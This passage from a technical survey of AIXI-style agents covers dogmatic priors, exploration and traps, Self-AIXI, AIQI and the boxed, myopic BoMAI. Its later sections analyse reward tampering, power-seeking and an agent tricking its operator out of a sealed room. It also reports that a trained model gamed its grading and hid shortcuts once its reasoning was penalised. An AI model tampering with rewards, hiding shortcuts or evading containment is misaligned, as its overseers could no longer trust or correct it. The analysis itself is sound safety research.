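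Leike later extended the proof to stochastic policies. The result therefore holds exactly for AIXItl and MC-AIXI, but this doesn't count in their favor, because even a self-destructive agent is Pareto optimal.

Under any universal prior, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy is still guaranteed to become accurate as it follows that policy. A dogmatic AIXI that keeps pulling the steady lever correctly expects a reward of ½ per step and is wrong only about the lever it never pulls.

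A more demanding standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires that, in every computable environment, an agent's value approach the best achievable from its current position. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails this standard under every universal prior. In some computable environment, its value stays ½ below the optimum from some step onward. This happens because AIXI eventually expects to lose more reward by exploring further than it would gain, so it stops exploring and never discovers if the environment later improves. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

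*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a reasonable prior. One action always pays ½. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the second action never paying and ¼ to it paying from the start, and spreads the remaining ¼ over later starting steps. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

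At the start, trying the uncertain action is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe one, so exploring is worthwhile. But if the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets no reward, it raises the probability that the action will never give reward to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again, even if the action starts giving reward at step 101. By the same arithmetic, a failure at any step from 9 onward ends exploration.

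### AIXItl under a dogmatic prior

We can infer exactly when AIXItl obeys a dogma by combining the two definitions. AIXItl takes the action of the admitted program with the highest claim, and no admitted program may claim more than its value under the mixture, which is now ξ′. After an obedient history, a program whose next action deviates has a value of at most ε/(1 + ε), so it can't validly claim more than ε. AIXItl therefore obeys whenever some admitted program that follows the dogma has a claim above ε. (This counts claims after the usual division by the history's probability, which Hutter omits.)

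This condition is easy to meet. If ε = 0.01 and the dogma is worth ½, a program with little computing time might have a valid claim of only 0.02 for obeying, but this underestimate still exceeds every valid claim for deviating. The dogma also continues to hold when control passes from one program to another, because any program selected with a claim above ε must obey at that step.

With very tight limits, AIXItl could escape the dogma by accident. Suppose the best obedient program can justify a claim of only 0.005, while a program that pulls the doubtful lever can justify 0.008. AIXItl then pulls the doubtful lever. If a reward follows, that refutes hell, and programs that use this lever can then make much higher claims. This is no safeguard, because the same weakness could lead AIXItl to ignore good reasons to avoid a real trap.

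The indifference prior would affect AIXItl differently from AIXI. If every policy has the same value, the highest claim shows only which program has the highest provable estimate of that value. By the definitions, AIXItl's behavior would then depend on which estimates can be proved, and on the tie-breaking rule only if the highest claims are equal.

Katayama's UCAI, the computable variant that keeps AIXI's planning tree, should also be vulnerable to a bad prior. Leike's later version of the proof gives each environment a twin that behaves identically until the agent first deviates from the dogma, then gives zero reward forever. If UCAI's language can express the dogma and an environment, it can normally also express the twin, and a designer could give the twins most of the prior weight. This too is an inference, since Katayama's theorems do not cover bad priors.

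### Punishment in a context tree

Leike and Hutter extend their conclusion beyond AIXI, arguing that any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to the agent's actions can become dogmatic if someone is free to reweight the prior. They name one notable exception, the class of all ergodic Markov decision processes, for an agent whose effective horizon grows without bound. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the agent's action and the current state, which the agent can see. An ergodic one has no permanent traps. The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry nearly all of the discounted weight.

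The exception comes from Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), which proves that a Bayesian agent of this kind eventually acts optimally. An agent with a growing horizon will eventually plan far beyond any temporary punishment, so the reward it loses by testing the dogma becomes negligible. The proof does not work for a fixed horizon. If the agent looks only six steps ahead, six steps without reward are as bad as never getting reward again. Leike points out that an agent with a bounded horizon can be stuck in a dogma even when its mixture contains only ergodic processes. MC-AIXI has a fixed horizon of a few steps, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

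A context tree can also represent a punishment that never ends, even though it sees only recent bits. Let the action and the reward be single bits, with action 0 as obedience. A tree with three leaves is enough:

- after action 1, the next reward is 0;
- after action 0, if the previous reward was 1, the next reward is 1;
- after action 0, if the previous reward was 0, the next reward is 0.

If the agent deviates once, it receives a reward of 0, and each 0 then leads to another, whatever the agent does. The tree needs only two bits of context because each new percept shows that the agent is being punished. With a maximum depth of two, CTW gives a tree of this shape a weight of 1/8.

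But CTW's standard prior is not dogmatic, because this weight is on the shape of the tree, not on the probabilities at its leaves. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator is symmetric between rewards and punishments, initially giving about a 6% chance that a leaf's probability of reward is below 0.01 and the same chance that it is above 0.99. An obedient agent has no data at the leaf for action 1, so this tree predicts a reward there with probability ½.

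A designer could make the prior dogmatic by starting the two punishing leaves with 100 imaginary zeros each and giving this tree nearly all the weight. The predicted chance of a reward after a deviation would then be ½ divided by 101, or about 0.5%. If obeying always brings a reward, an obedient agent never reaches either leaf, so real data would never correct the imaginary counts.

Bad luck can have a similar effect under the standard prior. Suppose the context is just the latest action. The agent knows from long experience that action 0 brings a reward half of the time, and it has never tried action 1, which brings a reward 90% of the time. An untried leaf also predicts ½, so the agent expects to lose nothing by trying action 1 and might find that it is better. When the agent tries it, there is a 10% chance that no reward comes.

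The estimate for action 1 then drops to ¼. With a six-step horizon, the estimator's formula implies that a second try isn't worthwhile, even with exact planning. The tree that ignores the action gives both actions the same expected reward, so it does not affect the choice. More experience of action 0 does not change the estimate for action 1. Without random exploration or a lucky error in the sampled search, at least one such agent in ten would settle for a reward of 0.5 per step when 0.9 was available.

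The random actions that Veness and colleagues added to their agent would soon correct the mistake. They would also overturn a dogma if the first deviations brought some reward.

### The agent that stays in its corner

Aslanides used AIXIjs to demonstrate a dogmatic prior in a running agent. The agent starts in a corner of a maze and believes, with high probability but not certainty, that the neighboring tiles are traps. An agent in a trap loses 5 points at every step forever, while an agent waiting in the corner loses 1 point per step. The real maze has no traps. Aslanides reports that the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run and never collected a reward.

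We can calculate how strong the belief has to be. With six steps left, waiting costs 6 points and a trap costs 30. Suppose that exploring would bring a total of +100 if there is no trap, and let p be the probability of a trap. The agent stays if

$$100\,(1-p)-30\,p\;<\;-6,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{106}{130}\approx 0.82 .$$

The threshold depends heavily on what the agent expects to find.

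| If there is no trap, exploring for six steps brings | The agent stays if the chance of a trap is above |
|---|---|
| +100 at every step | 0.96 |
| +100 in total | 0.82 |
| a one-in-ten chance of +100 in total, otherwise −6 | 0.31 |
| −6, the same as waiting | 0 |

When no dispenser seems within reach, even a slight suspicion of traps keeps the agent in place. An agent with fairly mild beliefs about traps can therefore behave in a maze with a distant dispenser as it would under a dogmatic prior. A longer horizon would help if the search could use it, because a dispenser found early keeps giving reward for the rest of the run.

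The demonstration confirms that an agent planning by sampled search acts on a dogmatic belief as the theory predicts for exact planning. Aslanides wrote the prior by hand for this purpose but doesn't report the probability it assigns to the traps, so we can't compare that probability with the threshold.

### The price of exploring

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its own beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends adding a good exploration method, such as Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were real for a whole effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero in every computable environment.

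This can take a long time. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, each draw has a 1/101 chance of picking an environment other than hell. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is about 459 steps, so the agent would obey for about 46,000 steps on average before its first such draw. Even then, the optimal policy for the environment it draws might not deviate.

Thompson sampling also did poorly in AIXIjs, in the ordinary maze without traps. None of 50 runs found the dispenser within the first 50 cycles. The agent guessed a location for the dispenser and kept to that guess for a whole horizon of 10 to 15 steps, although four steps on a tile without a reward rule it out with over 99% confidence. If the guessed location was beyond the planning horizon, the agent did nothing useful until its next guess.

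Another agent, Inq, explores more often when it expects to learn more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that if Inq's horizon is bounded, its value converges to the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment. It is still unknown whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can do this.

These guarantees do not protect the agent from traps. They compare the agent with the best policy *from its current position*, and in a trap with no way out, every action is equally good, so a trapped agent counts as optimal. Worse, an asymptotically optimal agent has to investigate traps, because one of them might contain a large reward.

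Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum. They prove that if an agent's value converges to the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, then any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent has no more recognizable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself in this sense "incapacitated". For a chess program this would be no loss, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose value converges only on average over time.

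The proof compares the real environment with a hypothetical one that eventually gives the maximum reward forever. Take any computable plan and any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, and suppose the agent carries out the plan in that situation only seven times. Some computable environment is identical to the real one until the eighth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never reaches the eighth time, so its experience is the same in both environments. But in the second one, it misses a chance at this permanent reward every time the situation recurs, so its value doesn't converge to the optimum there. This contradicts the assumption, and the same argument works for any finite number, so the agent must carry out every such plan infinitely often. If one plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of survival is 37% after 100 attempts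 and 1% after 459, and it continues to fall toward zero.

The dogmatic prior and this proof use very similar hypotheses, which agree with everything the agent has seen and differ only in what would follow an action it has not yet tried. AIXI can dismiss an imaginary heaven if its prior gives that hypothesis little weight, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to rule it out through repeated experiments. One of the paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly. This seemed unlikely and would have been crazy to test, but not testing it might have meant missing out on something wonderful.

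The theorem does not apply to AIXI, which may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues think stopping "seems like reasonable behavior" given the danger. The theorem does not apply to AIXItl either, because AIXItl is deterministic, and Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy converges to the optimum in every computable environment.

MC-AIXI's random exploration also does not meet the theorem's requirement. With the settings from the Tiger game, the probability of a random action decays so quickly that the agent would take only about 9,900 random actions even if it ran forever. After 100,000 cycles, the expected number still to come is less than one. If a better option appears only then, the agent will probably not discover it by chance.

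Even this limited exploration is dangerous if mistakes can be fatal. Suppose that once every thousand cycles the agent faces a choice of four actions, one of which destroys it. The agent will make about ten of these choices at random, and it has only about an 8% chance of surviving them all. If it instead acted at random 5% of the time forever, it would certainly be destroyed eventually, after about 80,000 cycles on average. Less exploration would reduce the danger but leave more false beliefs uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent explore by deferring to a mentor, which makes its safety depend on how well the mentor avoids traps.

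## Agents that learn values instead of searching ahead

AIXI and MC-AIXI evaluate an action by searching through what might follow it, up to their horizon. Most reinforcement learning agents used in practice don't search ahead. They learn an estimate of each action's Q-value and take the action with the highest estimate. The Q-value Q(h, a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows a given policy.

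Self-AIXI and AIQI, two agents related to AIXI, choose actions using learned values instead of searching ahead. Self-AIXI still has a model of its environment, but AIQI does not. Neither is computable in its ideal form, but researchers have run simplified versions of both that use context tree weighting.

### Self-AIXI and its model of itself

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, give the agent two mixtures. The mixture ξ over environments is the same as AIXI's. The mixture ζ averages over policies, and the agent uses it to predict its own actions. Whenever the agent acts, Bayes' rule raises the weight ω of the policies that predicted the action best:

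$$\omega(\pi\mid h,a)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}.$$

The agent's next action is

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a).$$

Self-AIXI maximizes only over its current action, whereas AIXI also maximizes over every later action. Self-AIXI assumes that its later actions will be the ones ζ predicts, even if those are poor choices.

Long plans can still emerge, because small improvements accumulate. For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor with a dispenser at the end, and its self-model ζ at first predicts that it will wander aimlessly. When the agent happens to stand next to the dispenser, it can tell that one step forward is best, and takes it. ζ learns to predict that step, so the next time the agent is two steps away, it expects to finish the walk and steps forward. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero do something similar when they train a network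 to predict the moves their search selects.

Catt and colleagues prove that in every environment μ in the agent's class,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h)\big]\;\to\;0,$$

where π<sub>S</sub> is Self-AIXI's policy. As experience grows, the average gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero, if ξ measures both. But the proof needs two assumptions.

One assumption is that the class of policies in ζ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues give no example of such a class. Wyeth and Hutter note that a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device behind reflective AIXI, makes such a class easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies this construction to self-predicting agents and shows that a computer can approximate it as closely as one likes.

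The other assumption is more problematic. It concerns the shortfall, which is how far the self-model's value falls below the best achievable value. The expected shortfall after the worst available action must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the agent's own action, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first shortfall can be at most 11% larger than the second.

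### Sink or swim

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a case where this assumption fails. An agent on an island wants to reach a better island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose staying gives a reward of ½ per step and the jump gives 0. After the jump, swimming gives 1 at every step and sinking gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. AIXI jumps because jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9, while staying is worth 0.5. Self-AIXI multiplies that 0.9 by s, the probability its self-model assigns to swimming. If s is ½, jumping seems to be worth only 0.45, so the agent stays.

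The agent would swim if it were in the water, since that is the better action there, but it never gets in and so never learns this. Policies that stay and would swim predict its actions exactly as well as policies that stay and would sink, so s never changes. This resembles the dogmatic prior, except that the agent's false belief is about itself.

The shortfall is 0.5 in the water and 0.4 on the island, so it is 25% larger in the water, but the assumption allows only 11%. While the agent stays put, the assumption holds only if s is above 5/9, which is exactly the level at which Self-AIXI would jump anyway. The example therefore supports Wyeth's complaint that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". Wyeth attempted a clearer theorem based on an explicit assumption of self-trust, but the attempt had a gap because the agent may underestimate actions it doesn't take.

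In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee repair the theorem by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small, fixed probability τ and otherwise follows the usual rule. Eventually it takes by chance an action it had avoided because it didn't expect to follow through, and it learns that it does follow through. This removes the need for the assumption about shortfalls, but the classes of environments and policies must still contain the true environment and the agent's own policy.

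### AIQI and its predicted returns

AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, goes further and drops the environment model. It predicts a single number for each action, the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels:

$$z_t=\frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H}\rfloor}{M},\qquad R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

With ten levels, for example, a return of 0.47 becomes 0.4. A Bayesian mixture ψ over return-predictors gives each level a probability, and the agent averages:

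$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_{z} z\;\psi(z\mid h,a).$$

AIQI takes the action with the highest average, except that with probability τ it picks an action at random.

A return only becomes known H steps later, so AIQI keeps N separate predictors, with N at least H, and uses them in rotation. If H and N are both 3, the predictor used at step 7 has learned from the returns that began at steps 1 and 4. The return from step 4 depends on the rewards at steps 4, 5 and 6, which are all known by step 7.

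Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above zero, AIQI can be configured so that, with probability 1, its value eventually stays within ε of the optimum in every environment of the class. AIXI has no such guarantee. The theorem requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that each predictor's class contains the true distribution of returns given AIQI's own behavior. This requirement is circular because AIQI's behavior depends on the predictors, but a reflective oracle again provides a solution.

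The proof begins with the standard result that a Bayesian mixture containing the truth learns to predict the history it is part of. Because every action always has some chance of being chosen at random, the predictions must also become accurate for short departures from AIQI's usual behavior. AIQI's action is then nearly the best one, assuming that it behaves as usual afterwards. Kim and Lee write δ<sub>1</sub> for what is still missing from this one-step optimum and δ<sub>∞</sub> for the full gap to the best policy, and show that

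$$\delta_\infty(h)\;\le\;\delta_1(h)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\infty(h')\big],$$

where h′ is the history one step later, after the action on which AIQI's policy and the best one differ most in value. Applying the inequality L times leaves a sum of small one-step gaps and a remainder of at most γ<sup>L</sup>. This chain replaces the assumption about shortfalls, for AIQI and for the repaired Self-AIXI.

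The theorem requires demanding settings. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, AIQI must predict returns over 917 steps to one part in 10,000, using at least 1,307 predictors, and act at random at most once in 10,000 steps on average. Like the other limit theorems, this one gives no bound on how long the learning takes.

AIQI also learns poorly from another agent's experience. Consider a task in which a first move of 1 leads to a reward of 1 if the agent then completes a fixed sequence and 0 otherwise, while any other first move leads to a reward of 0.2. Suppose AIQI learns from the record of a predecessor that completed the sequence one time in ten. It learns that a first move of 1 gives 0.1 on average, so it prefers the 0.2, because it estimates what the predecessor achieved rather than what a competent agent could. Kim and Lee prove that this can happen however long the record is. AIXI plans its own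 later moves, so it can learn from the same record that completing the sequence gives a reward of 1.

### What the experiments tested

The experiment on Self-AIXI still used search. Catt and colleagues took MC-AIXI-CTW and changed only its random rollouts, using a second context tree to predict the agent's own actions. Both agents ran once on each of five games for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per decision. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

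| Game | Random rollouts | Self-predicted rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the first two games and a clear advantage in the other three. Each game was run only once, so luck could account for some of the advantage. An advantage in this direction makes sense, though, because random rollouts undervalue any plan that needs several good moves in a row.

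Kim and Lee's AIQI-CTW predicts returns with context trees instead of searching ahead. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs each. For the same running time, AIQI-CTW earned more reward in all three, partly because it decides much faster and so completed 100,000 steps while MC-AIXI-CTW completed 10,000. They also cut MC-AIXI-CTW's search in the grid to 40 simulations per decision to keep the running time manageable.

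The theorem does not cover AIQI-CTW as tested. Its returns spanned 2 to 12 steps with 9 or 13 levels, and it used only as many predictors as there were steps in a return. The experiment shows that learning returns directly can work in small games. The agent had no way to tamper with its reward or damage itself in either experiment.

### Which safety results still apply

Both agents maximize the reward signal, so the incentive to wirehead remains. If the true environment always offers a way to tamper that is worth over ε more than honest work, the optimality theorem for AIQI implies that an ideal AIQI must eventually tamper. An agent that settled into honest work would stay more than ε below the optimum, which the theorem rules out. Self-AIXI with random exploration must also eventually tamper under the same condition. AIXI can stop exploring, so it might never find out that tampering works.

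How soon the agent finds a way to tamper with its reward depends largely on how many actions that takes. The agent Kim and Lee ran eventually acts at random 1% of the time. With four actions available, it would try a given action by chance about once every 400 steps. If that action captured the reward signal, the next H rewards would all count toward its estimated value, and the agent would probably repeat it. But a route of ten specific actions, none of which the agent already prefers, would come up about once in 10<sup>26</sup> attempts. As defined, AIQI-CTW can come to prefer a tampering route it has tried, but it has no model from which to deduce one.

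The ideal AIQI is harder to judge. Its class of return-predictors is so broad that some may simulate the world, including the wire that carries the reward. Such a predictor could forecast a high return for an act that AIQI has never tried. The definition doesn't rule this out, but no theorem implies that it will happen.

Self-AIXI has AIXI's model of the world, so it can foresee the effect of cutting a cable. If one action is enough to capture the reward signal, Self-AIXI should value that action much as AIXI does. The value it gives a longer plan depends on whether it expects to finish the plan. Suppose honest work is worth 0.5, a captured signal is worth 1 and the plan takes ten actions. If the self-model gives each of the nine later actions a probability of ½, Self-AIXI puts the chance of finishing at 1 in 512 and the gain from the first action at only about 0.001. A small loss of value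 would then deter it, while AIXI would accept a loss of almost 0.5. This protection weakens with each step of the plan the agent takes, because each step raises the probability that the self-model assigns to further steps.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that Self-AIXI would also seek power, meaning situations that keep many options open, both for reward and out of curiosity. It proves that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, but only "under suitable conditions". Such conditions can matter a lot because an agent that distrusts itself may turn down an option that AIXI would take, as in the island example.

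The 2016 theorem that a self-modifying agent will keep its current goals applies only if the agent can predict what a modified version of itself would do and score the result by its current utility function. AIQI can do neither, because it predicts only its future reward. If changing its goals led to higher rewards, AIQI would count the change as an improvement, regardless of the effect on the original task. This is an inference from the definitions.

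AIQI's returns reflect what the agent actually does later, including the effects of any damage to its planning. MC-AIXI may keep pressing the button that gives 1.1 but makes it pull a worthless lever for three steps. AIQI would learn that the four-step return is 1.1 after the button and up to 4 after the good lever, and would stop pressing the button. But it has to survive the damage to learn this, and probably has to be damaged more than once.

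Wyeth makes a similar case for a close relative of Self-AIXI, using a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it will misbehave there. But the same lack of trust in its own future actions keeps an agent on the island. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

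Constant exploration also changes the results about priors and death. As long as the grain of truth holds, no prior can keep AIQI in a bad dogma forever, because random actions eventually test it. But AIQI also eventually tries every fatal action that stays available. If one of its four actions were always fatal, it would survive for about 40,000 steps on average even at the theorem's rate of one random action in 10,000 steps, and for about 400 at the running agent's 1% rate.

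Catt and colleagues see a safety advantage in Self-AIXI's separate self-model, because people could inspect it on its own. This seems right for a self-model made of explicit policies, since people could check what the agent expects to do once it can access the mechanism that delivers its reward. They add that the advantage disappears if a black-box predictor replaces the self-model, and a large neural network would be such a predictor.

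### Whether trained language models approach AIXI

Large language models learn to predict text, and many then receive further training from reward. In July 2026 AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organization, argued that agents that keep learning from reward over long horizons converge toward some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It regards language models as the best approximation of AIXI so far, and hopes to port cautious variants of AIXI to them. It says that the convergence claim is not yet rigorous, and that it is unsure how closely such agents would resemble AIXI.

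*From AGI to ASI* gives part of the case for this view. Self-AIXI and AIQI show that a predictor could in principle replace most of AIXI's planning. Training a huge model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited version of the universal prediction behind ξ, and it improves with scale. Adding explicit search and planning to such a predictor might then produce a general agent. The paper calls these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. It leaves open how far models trained with reward learn to plan implicitly, and lists continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weak points of today's models.

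It also warns against comparing AIXI with a trained model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its counterpart is a network design and its training procedure. A trained model corresponds to AIXI after AIXI has seen the same data. This matters for wireheading because a model with fixed weights cannot learn a lasting habit from one successful act of tampering, while AIXI and AIQI never stop learning.

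The theorems about Self-AIXI and AIQI assume exact Bayesian averaging, a grain of truth and a single lifetime without resets. Nobody has shown that training a language model comes close enough to these conditions for the theorems' conclusions to hold.

Critics of AIXI Labs object that AIXI solves a different problem, because its definition makes reward the goal, while developers use reward as a signal to shape behavior. Developers mostly do this in short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel, after training on human text has already determined much of how the model generalizes. If a training method stopped conveying what they wanted, they would have a reason to change it. On this view, models could become far more capable without becoming more like AIXI. The critics accept that episodes may get longer, but expect this to happen only while the reward signal still conveys what developers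 want.

Episode length affects the incentive to tamper with the reward signal. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.9 per step, and tampering takes ten unrewarded steps, after which every step yields 1. Tampering then increases the total reward only in episodes of more than 100 steps. If tampering takes a single step, such as editing the file that grades the work, it increases the total in any episode longer than ten steps. Short episodes are therefore a reasonable protection against tampering that takes many steps, but a poor one when it takes only a few.

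Trained models sometimes game their grading. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon tried to do so in rare cases during training. Separately, Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer. This fits a learner that repeats whatever has scored well, as AIQI does. It is not evidence that the model values reward for its own sake, or that it would devise an untried way to seize the reward signal. But it is also a problem for the critics, because a signal meant to discourage shortcuts taught the model to stop mentioning them.

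## Guarantees proved for cautious variants of AIXI

Researchers have also modified AIXI so that they could prove the resulting agent safe in some respect. Of two such agents from 2020, one maximizes only the reward of its current episode, and the other plans for the worst of the hypotheses it considers plausible. Neither agent can run on a real computer in its general form, so their guarantees, like the warnings in earlier sections, may not hold for computable approximations.

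### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its actions are lines of text on a screen, and the operator types in its observations and rewards. If the operator asks to leave early, the episode ends before the door opens, and the remaining rewards are 0.

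BoMAI maximizes only the reward of the current episode. Its text can change the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until that episode's rewards are fixed. Even a successful plan to gain power outside would therefore not increase BoMAI's reward. To avoid the dangers of exploring by trial and error, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor control a whole episode, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. The probability that the mentor controls an episode falls to zero over time, and BoMAI's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

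Power outside the room is useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe this. Suppose it thinks that its reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell, not the number the operator types. It might then trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that changes the stored number. Past data cannot settle whether the reward is the typed number or the stored one, as with the display and the camera in the section on wireheading.

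### A prior that charges for memory

The remedy is a prior that favors the harmless hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program that can use only ℓ memory cells during an episode. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory and can work out what has happened outside. Its weight is proportional to λ<sup>ℓ</sup>, where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1.

In the memory-cell hypothesis, an episode's reward depends on outside events that the episode's actions cause. The program must simulate those events before it can output the reward, which should take extra cells. The harmless hypothesis can wait until the episode is over to simulate the outside world. With λ = ½, twenty extra cells reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million.

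Earlier priors of this general kind penalized running time. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that their safety result requires a limit on memory instead.

BoMAI plans with its single most probable model, not with a weighted average. The proof that this model eventually becomes harmless has three steps:

1. The most probable model eventually predicts accurately what happens when BoMAI acts as it does.
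2. If λ is small enough, this model very probably ends up using no more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model needs.
3. By assumption, every sufficiently accurate model that *isn't* harmless uses more memory than that.

Under the theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches one as λ approaches zero. A model is harmless here if the reward in it doesn't depend on outside events that the episode's own actions caused.

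The proof depends most on the assumption in its third step. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter looked for evidence for it on the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public ranking of reinforcement learning agents. Among agents with above-median scores, memory use grew with the size of the environment. This makes the assumption more plausible as a tendency, but the proof allows no exceptions, so a single compact model that was both accurate and harmful could break it.

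The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes harmless. Its designers offer only an informal argument about the time before then: the mentor's episodes can quickly teach BoMAI that opening the door ends its reward, probably long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. A very small λ also has a drawback, because it reduces the weight of the true model. If an accurate model needs 1,000 cells, λ = ½ multiplies its weight by 2<sup>−1000</sup>, and BoMAI may need a great deal of evidence to find it.

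Even a harmless BoMAI needn't be honest. It earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct.

### The episode boundary without the proof

The table compares the proof's requirements with what an engineer could supply today. Most of the entries are inferences from the definitions.

| The proof needs | With context trees | With a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The truth among the hypotheses | No, since a room with a person in it is not a bounded context tree | Unknown |
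| The most probable model, found exactly | CTW averages over all trees instead | Training finds a network that fits well, not necessarily the most probable one |
| A charge for memory used during an episode | The prior charges for branches, and every tree can use the same stretch of recent bits | Ordinary training makes no such charge |
| Exact planning to the end of the episode | Sampled search makes errors | Sampled search or learned values make errors |

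The episode boundary itself still works in a computable approximation. A search that stops adding up rewards at the end of the episode doesn't count later rewards, however crude its model is. MC-AIXI as Veness and colleagues built it has no such boundary, because its horizon moves forward with the agent. At the last step of one episode it would already be planning for the next, though this is easy to change.

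The argument about beliefs is much harder to carry over to computable approximations. A context tree doesn't model an outside world in which a memory cell could be tampered with, but a large network might well do so, and nothing in its training would favor a harmless version of that model.

Averaging over models also brings back part of the incentive to tamper that BoMAI avoids. Suppose honest work yields 0.9 of the possible reward, tampering yields all of it if the memory-cell hypothesis is true, and that hypothesis has a weight of 1%. If attempting to tamper loses no reward when the hypothesis is false, the attempt has an expected reward 0.001 higher than honest work. BoMAI ignores this difference because it has dropped the unlikely hypothesis. The second cautious agent depends on keeping unlikely hypotheses.

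### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent with a pessimism threshold β between 0 and 1. The agent lists its world-models from most to least probable and keeps them until their combined weight exceeds β. Call this plausible set M<sup>β</sup>. The agent then chooses the policy whose value is highest in its own worst case:

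$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in M^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h).$$

A pessimistic agent would hardly ever explore, so it has a mentor. At each step it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

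The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before and that a program can detect from the history, within the resource limits of the agent's model class. Nobody has to describe E to the agent. Let μ be the true environment and let μ<sub>E</sub> be its twin, which behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Writing w(μ<sub>E</sub>) for the twin's prior weight, the theorem becomes

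$$\Pr(\text{the agent itself ever causes }E\text{ for the first time})\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Until E happens, the truth and its twin make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. While the twin's current weight is above 1 − β, it must be in the plausible set, because all the other models together weigh less than β. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either prefers another action or defers. The twin could drop out of the set only if the evidence lowered the truth's weight, and the formula bounds the chance of that.

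This twin works almost the same way as the hell environment of the dogmatic prior, which stopped AIXI from trying a better lever, but here it stops the agent from causing a catastrophe. A pessimistic agent cannot distinguish the two cases, so it relies on the mentor to try actions that are both new and good.

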